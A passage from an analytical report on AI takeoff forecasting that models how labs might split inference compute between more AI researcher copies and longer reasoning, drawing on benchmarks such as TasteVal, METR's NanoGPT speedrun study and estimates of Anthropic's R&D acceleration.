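In response, they kept the existing distributions rather than settling on new taste parameters, and selected the simulations that matched the observed acceleration. In the median selected simulation, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Under Kokotajlo's parameters from December 2025, it would have reached that level around May 2030. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in the selected simulations is February 2027. This date moves later when they also require the acceleration in May 2026 to have been only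 1.2-fold, which rules out many of the simulations with the steepest growth.

The taste function alone gives a similar date. From median taste in September 2026, AI has 3.1 standard deviations to go. At Lifland's slope of 2.3 and twice the 2025 pace, closing that gap takes eight months, until about May 2027 (own calculation). Lifland and colleagues extrapolated taste linearly, usually from a lower starting point, and got July or September 2027. Their other simple methods gave dates as late as mid-2028. They also tried changing the parameters to explain why the model had been wrong, but reached no strong conclusions.

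All the post's authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028.

The second forecast depends on more than fast AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research, while people with longer timelines often expect the later step to wait for data from other fields. In the AI Futures Model, that step is just another research milestone. Tadepalli also thinks more compute for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, selecting simulations with a 1.7-fold effect from AI overstates AI's contribution and makes the forecast too early.

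Even within AI research, a single slope may be too simple. ronbodkin separates two kinds of taste: judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, and judging whether the measured result reflects what researchers care about. AI can practise the first against clear outcomes, but the second is hard to check. In ronbodkin's main scenario, each year of progress at the 2025 pace improves the first by 3 standard deviations and the second by 0.5, and expert-level AI arrives in February 2029. If both improve by 3, it arrives in June 2027. The slower rate is an assumption, and it delays expert-level AI by 20 months even though the first kind of taste improves equally fast in both cases.

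### Taste without a running cost

The AI Futures Model gives taste a direct effect on research but leaves out the compute needed to exercise it. Compute for running AI goes only to coding. If the cost of running an AI halved and nothing else about it changed, the company would get twice as much AI labour on the coding tasks that AI can do. In the earlier example, doubling all coding labour raised throughput by 13%, and the gain would be smaller once AI had made coding labour plentiful. Taste would not change, because it depends on effective compute, which depends only on training.

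Two companies that have trained equally good models therefore have equally good AI taste in the AI Futures Model, even if one lets its AI think for ten seconds about each experiment and the other lets it think for a week. The AI Futures Model also doesn't count the compute used for that thinking. It can't represent a choice between running more AI coders and giving an AI researcher more time to decide what the coders should build.

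The slope may already include some of the benefit of longer reasoning. The developers estimated it from AI's past movement through the human range, and AI systems have improved in recent years partly by using more inference compute per problem. When a commenter raised such gains as a limit on future progress, Lifland replied that he thought a large majority of the relevant recent gains had come from other sources. To the extent that they came from longer reasoning, the slope is too high, for the same reason that Davidson and Houlden's factor for post-training enhancements is too high.

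The November forecast has a similar problem. If Anthropic's researchers got better help partly because they let AI reason for longer, selecting simulations would still attribute the whole acceleration to the model's existing terms, such as better coding and better taste from training. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear. Progress could be faster than the model predicts, because a company can increase the reasoning budget immediately, without the training run that the August revision added. But on fixed hardware, the company can't keep increasing that budget indefinitely.

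Adding a reasoning budget would also require a rule for dividing compute. The reader who summarised the equations asked why the model uses fixed shares instead of the best allocation. One of the developers replied that "best" was hard to define. A company that wanted the highest effective compute by the end of the year would spend everything on experiments and then switch entirely to training, which seemed to the developer an unnatural way to run a lab. The developer also suspected that the fixed shares were inefficient because a chip was worth more in one use than in another.

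The commenter who described taste as a stock thought that an AI could design somewhat better experiments by reasoning for longer, by generating many plans and picking the best, or by combining and refining plans. The commenter tentatively expected the returns to this extra reasoning to diminish sharply until new experimental results came in, even for one long chain of thought.

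## Adding a term for reasoning budget

Most takeoff models assume that a lab uses growth in inference compute to run more instances, not to give each instance more compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) states this assumption explicitly. Letting the lab choose between these uses takes one extra variable.

### The term and its optimum

The derivation and numbers below are own calculations, except where they come from a named source. Let K be the inference compute that a lab uses for AI researchers, S its runtime efficiency and b the reasoning budget. The budget is in units of baseline efficiency, so when S doubles, the same amount of reasoning needs half as many chips. If one copy on the baseline budget uses one unit of compute, then:

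N = KS / b

research effort = N^p × Q(b)

N is the number of copies, p is the parallel exponent and Q(b) is the quality of each copy's work, which equals 1 on the baseline budget. Research effort is the AI researchers' contribution to the pace of progress. If it doubles, software improves twice as fast, for a given difficulty of finding improvements and a given amount of compute for experiments. Putting the first equation into the second gives:

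research effort = (KS)^p × Q(b) / b^p

The lab wants the budget that makes Q(b)/b^p as large as possible. Raising the budget by 1% means running 1% fewer copies, which reduces research effort by p per cent, but it also raises quality by a percentage equal to the quality elasticity. The best budget is therefore where the quality elasticity has fallen to p. If the elasticity is below p from the start, extra reasoning isn't worthwhile. If it never falls to p, the lab should run as few copies as it can.

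With p at 0.3, ten times as many copies double the pace, so a tenfold reasoning budget has to at least double quality to match them. Davidson and Houlden's range for p runs from 0.15, where quality would have to rise 1.4 times, to 0.6, where it would have to rise 4 times. The evidence for p is weak, since it depends on the crowding exponent λ, about which Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence.

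The formula also assumes that the lab gives each task a sensible budget. AI systems may be bad at setting these budgets themselves. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) tested reasoning models on an exam with one token budget for all the questions, which differed in difficulty and points. The models mostly worked through the questions in order, used too many tokens on the early ones and ignored how many points each was worth. When asked to plan first, they spread the tokens more evenly but still did not favor the questions worth more points. A lab whose AI researchers behaved like this would get less quality from the same compute, unless it set the budget for each task itself.

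### Labour, speed or taste

A modeller can put quality in three places in Davidson and Houlden's equations, and each implies a different threshold. With λ at 0.6 and labour's share α at 0.5:

| Quality treated as | Research effort | Elasticity needed | Quality needed from a tenfold budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra labour | (N × Q)^(λα) | 1 | 10 times |
| Extra speed | N^(λα) × Q^α | λ = 0.6 | 4 times |
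| Better taste | N^(λα) × Q | λα = 0.3 | 2 times |

If quality counts as labour, one researcher who is ten times as good contributes the same as ten ordinary researchers, with the same loss from crowding. Giving one researcher ten times the reasoning budget then makes sense only if it makes that researcher at least as useful as ten, because the lab could use the same compute to run ten ordinary researchers.

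In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) again raises the problem of geniuses and crowds, arguing that counting this way implies that enough first-year computer science students would outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model avoids the problem by dividing research into tasks, some of which AI cannot do no matter how many copies there are. For each task that AI can do, the model still treats quality and cost as interchangeable, so doing the task outstandingly well is equivalent to doing it adequately at low cost. Tadepalli considers this more acceptable for a single task than for research as a whole.

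Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also include researcher quality in the labour term. They write effective AI labour as C^γ × K, where C is the model's capability, K is inference compute and γ is the return to capability relative to more inference. A more capable model can therefore do more with each chip, but effective labour is the same whether the lab divides the chips among many AI researchers that reason briefly or a few that reason at length.

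Treating quality as speed removes the crowding, but labour's limited share still limits the gain. This suits reasoning that produces cleaner code or finds bugs sooner. The AI Futures Model treats quality as taste, which multiplies the whole pace of research, so its approach suits reasoning about which experiment to run and what the result means.

The thresholds look very different partly because they use different units. In these equations, making a researcher worth ten copies, making it four times as fast and doubling its taste each double the pace of research. If a lab could directly measure the research speedup from longer reasoning, it wouldn't matter which term the modeller used to represent quality. The choice matters because the available evidence is usually in other units, such as test scores or the number of people who could do the same work.

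In TasteVal, a benchmark of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, Sherburn defines taste as a multiplier on compute for experiments, so a researcher with twice the taste reaches the same score in half the time on the same hardware. If experiments take up nearly all of the time, this doubles the pace, and the threshold of 0.3 applies. A modeller could easily misread "twice the compute" as a cluster twice the size, which raises the pace by only 23% in Davidson and Houlden's law of motion and returns the threshold to 1. Sherburn warns against treating a longer run and a larger cluster as the same, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

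### A million copies or ten thousand

Suppose a lab has enough compute to run a million copies at the baseline reasoning budget, and p is 0.3. The first tenfold increase in that budget triples quality, the next doubles it, and the one after that raises it by 50%. These returns are invented for illustration. The last three columns show research effort for each way of treating quality.

| Reasoning budget | Copies | Quality | As labour | As speed | As taste |
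|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 3 | 44 | 55 | 95 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 6 | 27 | 39 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 15 | 24 | 71 |

If quality is taste, ten thousand copies with a hundred times the baseline budget each produce about 95 units of effort, compared with 63 for a million copies on the baseline budget. Running a hundredth as many copies divides effort by four, but the remaining researchers are six times as good. The lab would need about four times as much inference compute to get the same improvement by adding copies.

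Raising the budget from tenfold to hundredfold brings no gain here, because it doubles quality but leaves fewer copies, which halves the pace. On a smooth curve fitted through the quality figures, the best budget is about thirtyfold, with about 30,000 copies and an effort of 99. A lab that misjudged this budget by a factor of three would lose only about 4% of its research effort.

The choice of p matters much more. At 0.15, raising quality is still worthwhile at a thousandfold budget, where effort is more than three times the baseline. At 0.6, even the first tenfold increase in budget would slow research down. If a quality of 3 means only that a researcher does the work of three copies, the lab should stay with the baseline budget at any of these values of p.

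### A higher level with the same exponent

It might seem that a lab with the option of longer reasoning would also gain more from each further improvement in its software. In the basic formula, it doesn't. Call the best achievable value of Q(b)/b^p M. Research effort at the best budget is then:

research effort = M × (KS)^p

M depends on how quality responds to reasoning and on p, but not on S. In the example, M is about 1.5. If runtime efficiency improves tenfold, the lab can run 100,000 copies, each with the hundredfold reasoning budget, and effort doubles from 95 to 190. Effort would also double for a lab running only short-reasoning copies. If the lab instead kept its 10,000 copies and gave each a thousandfold budget, effort would rise only to 143. So once a lab has found the best reasoning budget, it should use further efficiency gains to run more copies.

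The growth rate of software becomes:

growth rate = constant × M × S^(p − β)

M shortens every software doubling by the same proportion. With Davidson and Houlden's median parameters, the first doubling after full automation would take 7.6 days instead of 11.4, but each later doubling would still take 96.6% as long as the one before. Their model may already include this gain, because they set the initial speed-up from surveys and rough estimates, and the people who supplied these may have imagined AI researchers that think at length.

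M can't be less than 1, because the lab can always keep the baseline budget. Leaving M out therefore understates the pace or makes no difference. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) similarly argues that models based on efficiency describe a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. He considers them something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research that makes it more intelligent. But the lab gains only once from moving to the best reasoning budget, whereas research into intelligence can keep producing better systems.

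Tadepalli finds a comparable limit on automating more tasks. If compute is fixed and efficiency doesn't improve, an AI that learns to do more kinds of research spreads the same chips over more work. Efficiency gains act like population growth, and without them the AI research workforce stays the same size.

The exponent changes if crowding gets worse as the number of copies grows. Suppose p drops from 0.3 to 0.15 above ten thousand copies. Running ten times as many copies would then raise effort only 1.4 times, while increasing the reasoning budget from a hundredfold to a thousandfold would raise it 1.5 times. The lab would therefore put at least some of its efficiency gains into reasoning, and effort would grow with an exponent of about 0.18 instead of 0.15. Longer reasoning offsets part of the loss from crowding, but the exponent is still lower than the original 0.3. If extra copies added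 nothing, the exponent would equal the quality elasticity.

Better models may also gain more from reasoning. A tenfold efficiency gain might come with a new model that is no better on the baseline budget, but whose quality rises ninefold instead of sixfold on a hundredfold budget. Effort would then triple instead of doubling, giving an exponent of 0.48. A modeller who compared the two models only on short tasks would miss the difference. Cunningham and colleagues also expect a strong interaction between capability and inference compute, but they draw a more pessimistic conclusion, that slow growth in inference compute could hold research back if a capable model needs a lot of inference to be useful.

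Finally, the quality elasticity might stay above p. With an elasticity of 0.4, for example, every tenfold increase in the budget would raise quality 2.5 times, and the lab would keep cutting the number of copies until it reached the fewest it could work with. All further gains would go into reasoning by those copies, and effort would grow with an exponent of 0.4. Unless one of these three conditions holds, the reasoning budget affects the starting pace but not r, the software feedback parameter.

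### Picking the best of many experiments

How quickly quality levels off depends on what the extra reasoning does. *Pseudocode for the model*, an early AI Futures draft of a takeoff model, uses a simple mechanism that starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each has a running time, a time for design, coding and analysis, and an expected improvement in algorithms, all drawn from lognormal distributions. A research team with taste T picks T experiments at random and runs the one with the largest expected improvement per unit of serial working time.

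The draft doesn't connect T to compute, but there is a natural way to do so. If thinking up and assessing each candidate experiment takes a fixed amount of reasoning, a team with ten times the reasoning budget can consider ten times as many candidates. Quality is then the value of the best candidate, and its elasticity with respect to that budget depends on how common exceptional experiments are.

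In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) works out how the best of n random draws improves as n grows. After n draws, the chance that the next one beats all the others averages 1/n, whatever the distribution. The size of the improvement depends on the distribution's upper tail. In a Pareto distribution, where the chance of exceeding a value x falls as x^(−a), the best draw grows as n^(1/a). Improvements become rarer but large enough to compensate, so the elasticity of the best draw with respect to n stays at 1/a. In a lognormal distribution, the best draw grows roughly as exp(√ln n), so the elasticity falls as n increases. An exponential distribution has an even thinner tail, and its best draw grows only with the logarithm of n.

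The table shows the factor by which the best candidate's median value rises with each tenfold increase in the number of candidates considered. The spread is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of an experiment's value. An experiment one standard deviation above the median is worth 2.7 times the median if the spread is 1, and 1.6 times if it is 0.5.

| Candidates considered | Pareto, a = 2 | Pareto, a = 5 | Lognormal, spread 1 | Lognormal, spread 0.5 |
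|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 10 to 100 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

With p at 0.3, an increase is worthwhile if the figure is above 2. Under a Pareto distribution, no intermediate budget is best. If a is below about 3.3, the lab should keep considering more candidates indefinitely, and if a is higher, it should consider hardly any. Lognormal values give a definite optimum, but it depends heavily on the spread. With a spread of 1, the lab should consider about 600 candidates for each experiment, which would triple its research effort compared with choosing at random. With a spread of 0.5, it should consider about four, for a gain of only 9%.

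Real researchers don't choose at random, so a lab starts some way down the table. If its AI researchers already do as well as someone who considers a hundred candidates, they already have the large gains shown in the first two rows.

These figures also assume that the team can rank its candidates perfectly, which would require knowing each experiment's result before running it. If the logarithm of each experiment's value and the team's estimate of it instead follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, this changes the returns to more candidates as much as halving the spread would. The best number of candidates then falls from about 600 to four. Whether long reasoning about experiments is worthwhile may therefore depend more on how well the AI can predict results than on how many ideas it can produce.

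Models are still far from perfect at predicting experiment results. Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, given a description of each experiment and the results of earlier ones in the same run. Repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation between repeated runs kept the average error from going below about 0.21. The best models closed about half of the gap between these two figures. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it by October 2030.

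The candidates may not be independent either, because an AI that proposes a thousand experiments may mostly be proposing variations on the same few. Sherburn classified 540 of the models' official TasteVal submissions by novelty and found that all their components already existed in the literature. The stronger submissions mostly combined known methods. The human experts' submissions contained no wholly new components either.

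Combining known methods still leaves plenty of candidates, because N methods can form 2^N combinations. Jones shows that if researchers could evaluate all of these as N grew exponentially, even a thin-tailed distribution would support steady exponential progress. But the number of evaluations would have to grow much faster than exponentially, and a reasoning budget that grows at a steady percentage rate would fall far short.

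A large T can also worsen crowding. If ten teams each searched the whole pool and ranked it perfectly, they would all choose the same experiment unless they coordinated. The formula N^p × Q(b) treats the number of researchers and their quality as independent, so it may overestimate the combined output of many copies of the same model reasoning carefully from the same information.

### Thinking time and waiting time

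The formula also implicitly assumes that researchers finish tasks at the same rate whatever their reasoning budget. This is reasonable if the extra reasoning happens in parallel, as when several instances assess different candidates. But a single long chain of thought takes time in proportion to its length, unless the hardware can run the model faster.

Suppose an AI researcher on the baseline budget thinks for an hour and then runs an experiment for a day, so each round takes 25 hours. At the same thinking speed, a round takes 34 hours with ten times the reasoning and 124 hours with a hundred times. Because each researcher finishes fewer rounds, its daily compute use grows less than its reasoning budget, and the lab can run more copies than in the earlier example. Even so, research effort would be 77 with a tenfold budget and 31 with a hundredfold budget, instead of 95 for both, which would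 make the hundredfold budget worse than no extra reasoning.

Thinking in parallel avoids the delay of serial reasoning, but the lines of thought cannot build on each other. Whether parallel or serial reasoning works better depends on the method. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that prompting a model to continue one chain of reasoning could make its answers worse, while parallel attempts kept accuracy steady or improved it. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) studied a sequential method that gives the model only its highest-scoring earlier attempts to build on. With an imperfect scorer, this method provably uses compute better than generating attempts independently and keeping the best. Serial reasoning seems worth the delay mainly when each step gives the next one something useful.

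Researchers can also think while their experiments run. Sherburn tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 that had to keep generating tokens during each experiment until it had produced at least 200,000 or the experiment had finished. In the example above, researchers could do up to 24 hours of thinking while waiting for each result, so a tenfold budget would add no time. But any thinking that depends on the result would still have to happen after the experiment finished.

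Long experiments also make extra copies less useful. In *Pseudocode for the model*, better AI speeds up the design, coding and analysis of experiments but not their running time, and each team can run at most three experiments at once. If an experiment runs for 24 hours of a 25-hour round, even infinitely fast thinking would allow only 4% more rounds. Once researchers fill every experiment slot, adding more can help only by improving the choice of experiments. A lab in this position should move compute from copies to reasoning, as it should when crowding gets worse, because extra copies add less.

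Training runs impose longer waits. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that a run can take three months or more, although labs can improve an existing model in the meantime through further post-training. Davidson and Houlden's results barely changed when they tested a version of their model in which, whenever the pace of progress doubles, the lab has to give up one doubling of software to make training twice as fast.

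That version assumes training can keep getting shorter. Ord thinks this is highly unlikely to continue without limit, and he argues that how explosive growth can be depends largely on how long each round of the feedback loop takes. If that time has a minimum, progress can't become infinite by any finite date, however much each new AI improves on the last. If each round also improves AI by a fixed proportion, growth eventually becomes exponential at a steady rate.

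More reasoning can make each round more productive, but it can't shorten a round below its minimum duration. If each round takes three months, an AI that doubles in capability every round would improve 16-fold in a year, and one that triples would improve 81-fold.

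## What extra inference has been measured to buy

With a parallel exponent of 0.3, longer reasoning beats more copies only if a tenfold increase in the reasoning budget at least doubles research quality. The available studies mostly measured things other than research quality, such as skill at a board game or the cost of speeding up a training script, so most of their results need converting before they can be used to estimate the quality elasticity.

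### Exchange rates between training and inference

The oldest evidence is about how much extra inference can make up for less training. Andy Jones trained many agents to play the board game Hex and reported in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) that ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search during play. Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI compared several techniques in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023) and found that 10 to 100 times as much inference could typically replace about ten times as much training, the same range that *GATE* uses. Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) gives separate rates for pretraining and reinforcement learning. As Lifland reads them, replacing ten times as much pretraining takes about 30 times as much inference, but replacing ten times as much reinforcement learning takes only about three times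 as much.

Converting these rates into a quality elasticity requires an estimate of how much extra training helps research. In his corrected check, Davidson estimated that a tenfold increase in effective compute gives a 2.2-fold gain from improved capability alone. With that figure, the quality elasticity is 0.29 at Andy Jones's rate, 0.17 to 0.34 across Villalobos and Atkinson's range, and 0.23 at Ord's pretraining rate. Ord's rate for reinforcement learning would give an elasticity three times as high as his pretraining rate does, but only if ten times as much reinforcement learning were worth as much as ten times the effective compute, and Ord thinks it is worth far less. With Lifland's December 2025 estimate of how fast taste improves, the elasticity for Villalobos and Atkinson's range falls to between 0.12 and 0.25 (own calculations).

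So longer reasoning is at or somewhat below break-even at these exchange rates. The rates are weak evidence, because a research plan has no clear winner as a Hex position does, and because they hold only over limited ranges, which for Villalobos and Atkinson's rate is one or two orders of magnitude of inference compute.

Lifland's main objection is about what happens outside those ranges. Discussing the AI Futures Model, he compared GPT-4 with GPT-5, a step the model treats as a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. By Ord's rates, a lab could match that improvement with a million times as much inference if the improvement had come from pretraining, or a hundred times as much if it had come from reinforcement learning. Lifland thought neither number held for hard tasks. He pointed to METR's plots of time horizon against tokens used, where time horizon is the length of task, in human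 working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. GPT-4o, a somewhat later model than GPT-4, levels off at about ten minutes however many tokens it uses, while GPT-5 gets past two hours.

The cost of matching GPT-5 with GPT-4o therefore depends on the task. For ten-minute tasks, GPT-5 looks slightly more expensive on METR's graph, though Lifland recalled that the graph overstates GPT-5's costs. For tasks of two hours, or even twenty minutes, GPT-4o can't match GPT-5 on any practical budget. Lifland said this was a little oversimplified, since models succeed only some of the time at tasks of any length. He also gave the example of Anthropic, which went in about two months from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5. The newer model needed a fifth as many tokens for a high score on a coding benchmark and cost 1 to 1.7 times as much per token.

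This is a good argument against extrapolating an exchange rate over many factors of ten. It is weaker against a reasoning-budget term, because a lab deciding how to divide its chips already has its best model and can't choose the next one instead. Running more copies of GPT-4o wouldn't complete two-hour tasks either. The curves do show that the quality elasticity can drop to zero at some budget, which depends on the model.

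### Longer runs on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR's July 2026 expenditure-horizon study tested agents on AI research rather than games or coding tasks. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human make equal progress on an optimisation problem. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets, and the human on larger ones. The test problem was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

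On the human side, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which had taken about 140 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, and scaled up the estimates because the model had underestimated the interviewees' hours. This gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The true cost could be much higher. METR left out the research literature that contributors drew on, and according to the interview notes, one contributor spent about 500 hours on background thinking over the year. Spread over that contributor's 18 records, this would add about 28 hours to each (own calculation).

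METR then gave six models one long run each, starting from the record of March 2026. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days, with continuous access to 32 GPUs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when re-tested. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the best result, an improvement of about 1.5%, and the contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 60% of that gain. GPT-5.5 achieved an improvement of about 1%, of which the maintainer would have accepted roughly 50%. The maintainer described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

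The horizons depend heavily on the price of human work. If human work on a 1% improvement cost $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120, and at $10,000 it would rise to $14,400. The ranking of the two leading models stays roughly the same.

For three of the newer models, gains grew roughly with the logarithm of spending into the thousands of dollars, so each doubling of the budget added about the same amount. As spending rises, each further 1% therefore adds a smaller percentage to the total gain. Once spending reaches about 28 times the level where gains began, another 1% adds only 0.3% (own calculation). By contrast, METR assumes that human progress stays proportional to spending over the range it considers.

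That isn't yet a quality elasticity, because a bigger budget in this study paid for more experiments as well as more inference. Experiments took 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and only the remainder paid for inference. METR suspects that the agents ran experiments wastefully because the GPUs were always available. The human contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." They spent $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing, and their total bill for 25 records was about as large as the experiment bill for a single $10,000 agent run.

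If thinking is a fifth of an agent's costs, doubling it breaks even when it makes a quarter of the experiments unnecessary. The break-even saving is 11% of experiments if thinking is a tenth of costs, and 43% if it is three tenths (own calculations). METR didn't vary thinking and experiments separately, so the study can't show whether doubling the thinking would save that many experiments.

METR uses what it calls an apple-picking model to explain why running an agent that beats a human with a $1,000 budget twice wouldn't double the gain. If an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, it soon exhausts them, and a second copy is limited to the same kinds, with fewer left to find. Longer reasoning would help only if it let the agent find other kinds. On a problem like this, the returns to copies and to longer reasoning could both be close to zero after the early gains, leaving a better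 model as the only way to make further progress.

These results are already out of date for the strongest models. Sherburn plotted scores against total cost for four research tasks and found that Claude Opus 5.5 consistently outscored human experts for less money, so it has no expenditure horizon within the budgets observed. The tasks were new, and no community of experts had spent two years optimising them, so this doesn't show that Opus 5.5 would do the same on NanoGPT. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

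### Reasoning effort and research taste

TasteVal, P-Zero Research's benchmark of experimental research taste, comes closest to measuring a quality elasticity, because it varied one model's reasoning while holding its experiment budget fixed. In each trial, the model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every trial, runs the experiments on one GPU. The model has 40 GPU-hours for experiments. Its own tokens don't count towards that limit, but it must finish within 120 hours. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used their best attempt on each of the eight tasks as the baseline, with a taste multiplier of 1.

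The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025 the multipliers of leading models have doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. Sherburn ran nearly all the reasoning models at their highest setting, so the trend reflects any growth in how much the models reason as well as better training.

For the test of reasoning, Sherburn ran Claude Opus 5.0 at low, medium and maximum effort, and in the variant that had to keep thinking while its experiments ran. The multipliers were 0.58, 0.97, 1.29 and 2.11, respectively. The last isn't directly comparable with the others. On the same six tasks, the forced-thinking variant was 1.38 times as efficient as maximum effort, not 1.64 times as the separate multipliers would suggest.

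Sherburn's text doesn't give the number of tokens used at each setting, but break-even points can be calculated without it. The last column shows the largest increase in the researcher's inference that each gain would justify. These figures are this report's own calculations, using a parallel exponent of 0.3 and again assuming that experiments take nearly all the time.

| Change in reasoning | Gain in taste | Largest worthwhile increase in inference |
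|---|---|---|
| Low to medium | 1.67 times | 5.6 times |
| Medium to maximum | 1.33 times | 2.6 times |
| Maximum to forced thinking | 1.38 times | 2.9 times |
| Low to maximum | 2.2 times | 14 times |

The costs allow a rough estimate of the elasticity for the step to forced thinking, which raised the cost of the whole run by 53%. Dividing the logarithm of the gain by the logarithm of the cost increase gives an elasticity of about 0.76. This is too high, because the total cost includes GPU time, the coding agent and several monitoring models, while nearly all of the increase presumably came from the researcher. Sherburn's averages imply that a maximum-effort run cost about $260, including $100 of GPU time, and that forced thinking added about $140. If the researcher accounted for all of the other $160, its inference spending rose 1.9-fold and the elasticity is about 0.5. If it accounted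 for half, its inference spending rose 2.7-fold and the elasticity is about 0.3 (own calculations).

The best available measurement is therefore at or a little above break-even, but very imprecise. The 95% interval for the gain of 1.38 runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so forced thinking may have made no difference or even done harm. If the researcher accounted for half of the $160, the elasticity could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.8 (own calculation). A human expert's run cost $9,123 on average, against $282 for Opus 5.5, so a lab could raise the model's budget more than thirtyfold before matching what it would pay a person. The measurement covers only a two- or threefold increase, which is too narrow a range to tell whether returns would hold up that far.

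The transcripts suggest a mechanism. With forced thinking, Opus 5.0 commonly wrote down numerical predictions before seeing results, listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment, and searched the literature much more widely. It cancelled 3.4 experiments per run, compared with 1.25 at maximum effort. One would expect these habits to save GPU time. They helped the quality of the final result less, and Sherburn found only a slight improvement on average.

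Extra inference also matched a newer model here, in that the forced-thinking version of Opus 5.0 was the only one that Sherburn couldn't distinguish statistically from Opus 5.5. This can still fit Lifland's view, because the two models were one release apart rather than a factor of 10,000 apart in effective compute, and the older model with forced thinking cost 42% more to run than the newer one. Sherburn estimates that forced thinking gained the equivalent of 1.4 months of progress at the recent rate.

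It is doubtful how far this carries over to a frontier lab, because each task provides a quick and reliable score. When Sherburn removed that score from four tasks, so that the models had to work out their own measures of progress, the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The multiplier of an older model, Opus 4.5, fell by a similar proportion. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. Sherburn didn't vary reasoning effort in this version. That test would have been more informative, because longer thinking might help more when feedback is poor, or it might lead a model further along a mistaken path.

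A second benchmark, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tests judgement without any feedback. Models had to predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. There are 92 pairs, and the estimated agreement among human researchers is 77%. Claude Fable 5 improved from 48% at low effort, which is no better than guessing, to 60% at maximum effort, a difference of about 11 pairs.

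If the model's estimates and the researchers' preferences both follow bell curves, choosing correctly 60% of the time corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between them, and 77% to a correlation of 0.75. More reasoning clearly improves the model's judgement, but a correlation of 0.3 would still be too low to make it worthwhile to think up ten candidate experiments instead of one. Quality would rise by a factor of 1.6, short of the doubling required, if preferences tracked the true value of experiments and experiments varied as in the wider lognormal example of the previous section (own calculations). Human preferences are also only a stand-in for results, since researchers can agree on a proposal that turns out badly.

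### Speed-ups measured across a whole lab

None of these tests measures how much AI speeds up a real lab. In the most thorough attempt, a report on Anthropic, METR estimates that the pace of progress has roughly doubled and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the report, and METR took no payment apart from free tokens.

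The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. METR gets a lower figure when it includes other developers' models. It suggests this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than others do.

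Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025. The models behind the estimate include some that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that adding the recent internal models raised the figure from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump.

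The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than the public can. Even if that estimate is right, it doesn't show whether the companies run a huge number of short jobs or far fewer long ones.

Several other estimates are of how much AI helps individual staff rather than how much it speeds up the whole lab's progress on its models. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Anthropic's employees reported an average coding speed-up of 4x in April 2026, while METR found only 1.04x to 1.2x in a study of developers and warned that these figures were biased downwards. Kwa (2026) concluded from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code that coding agents alone must have more than doubled its researchers' productivity, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though others at METR disagree.

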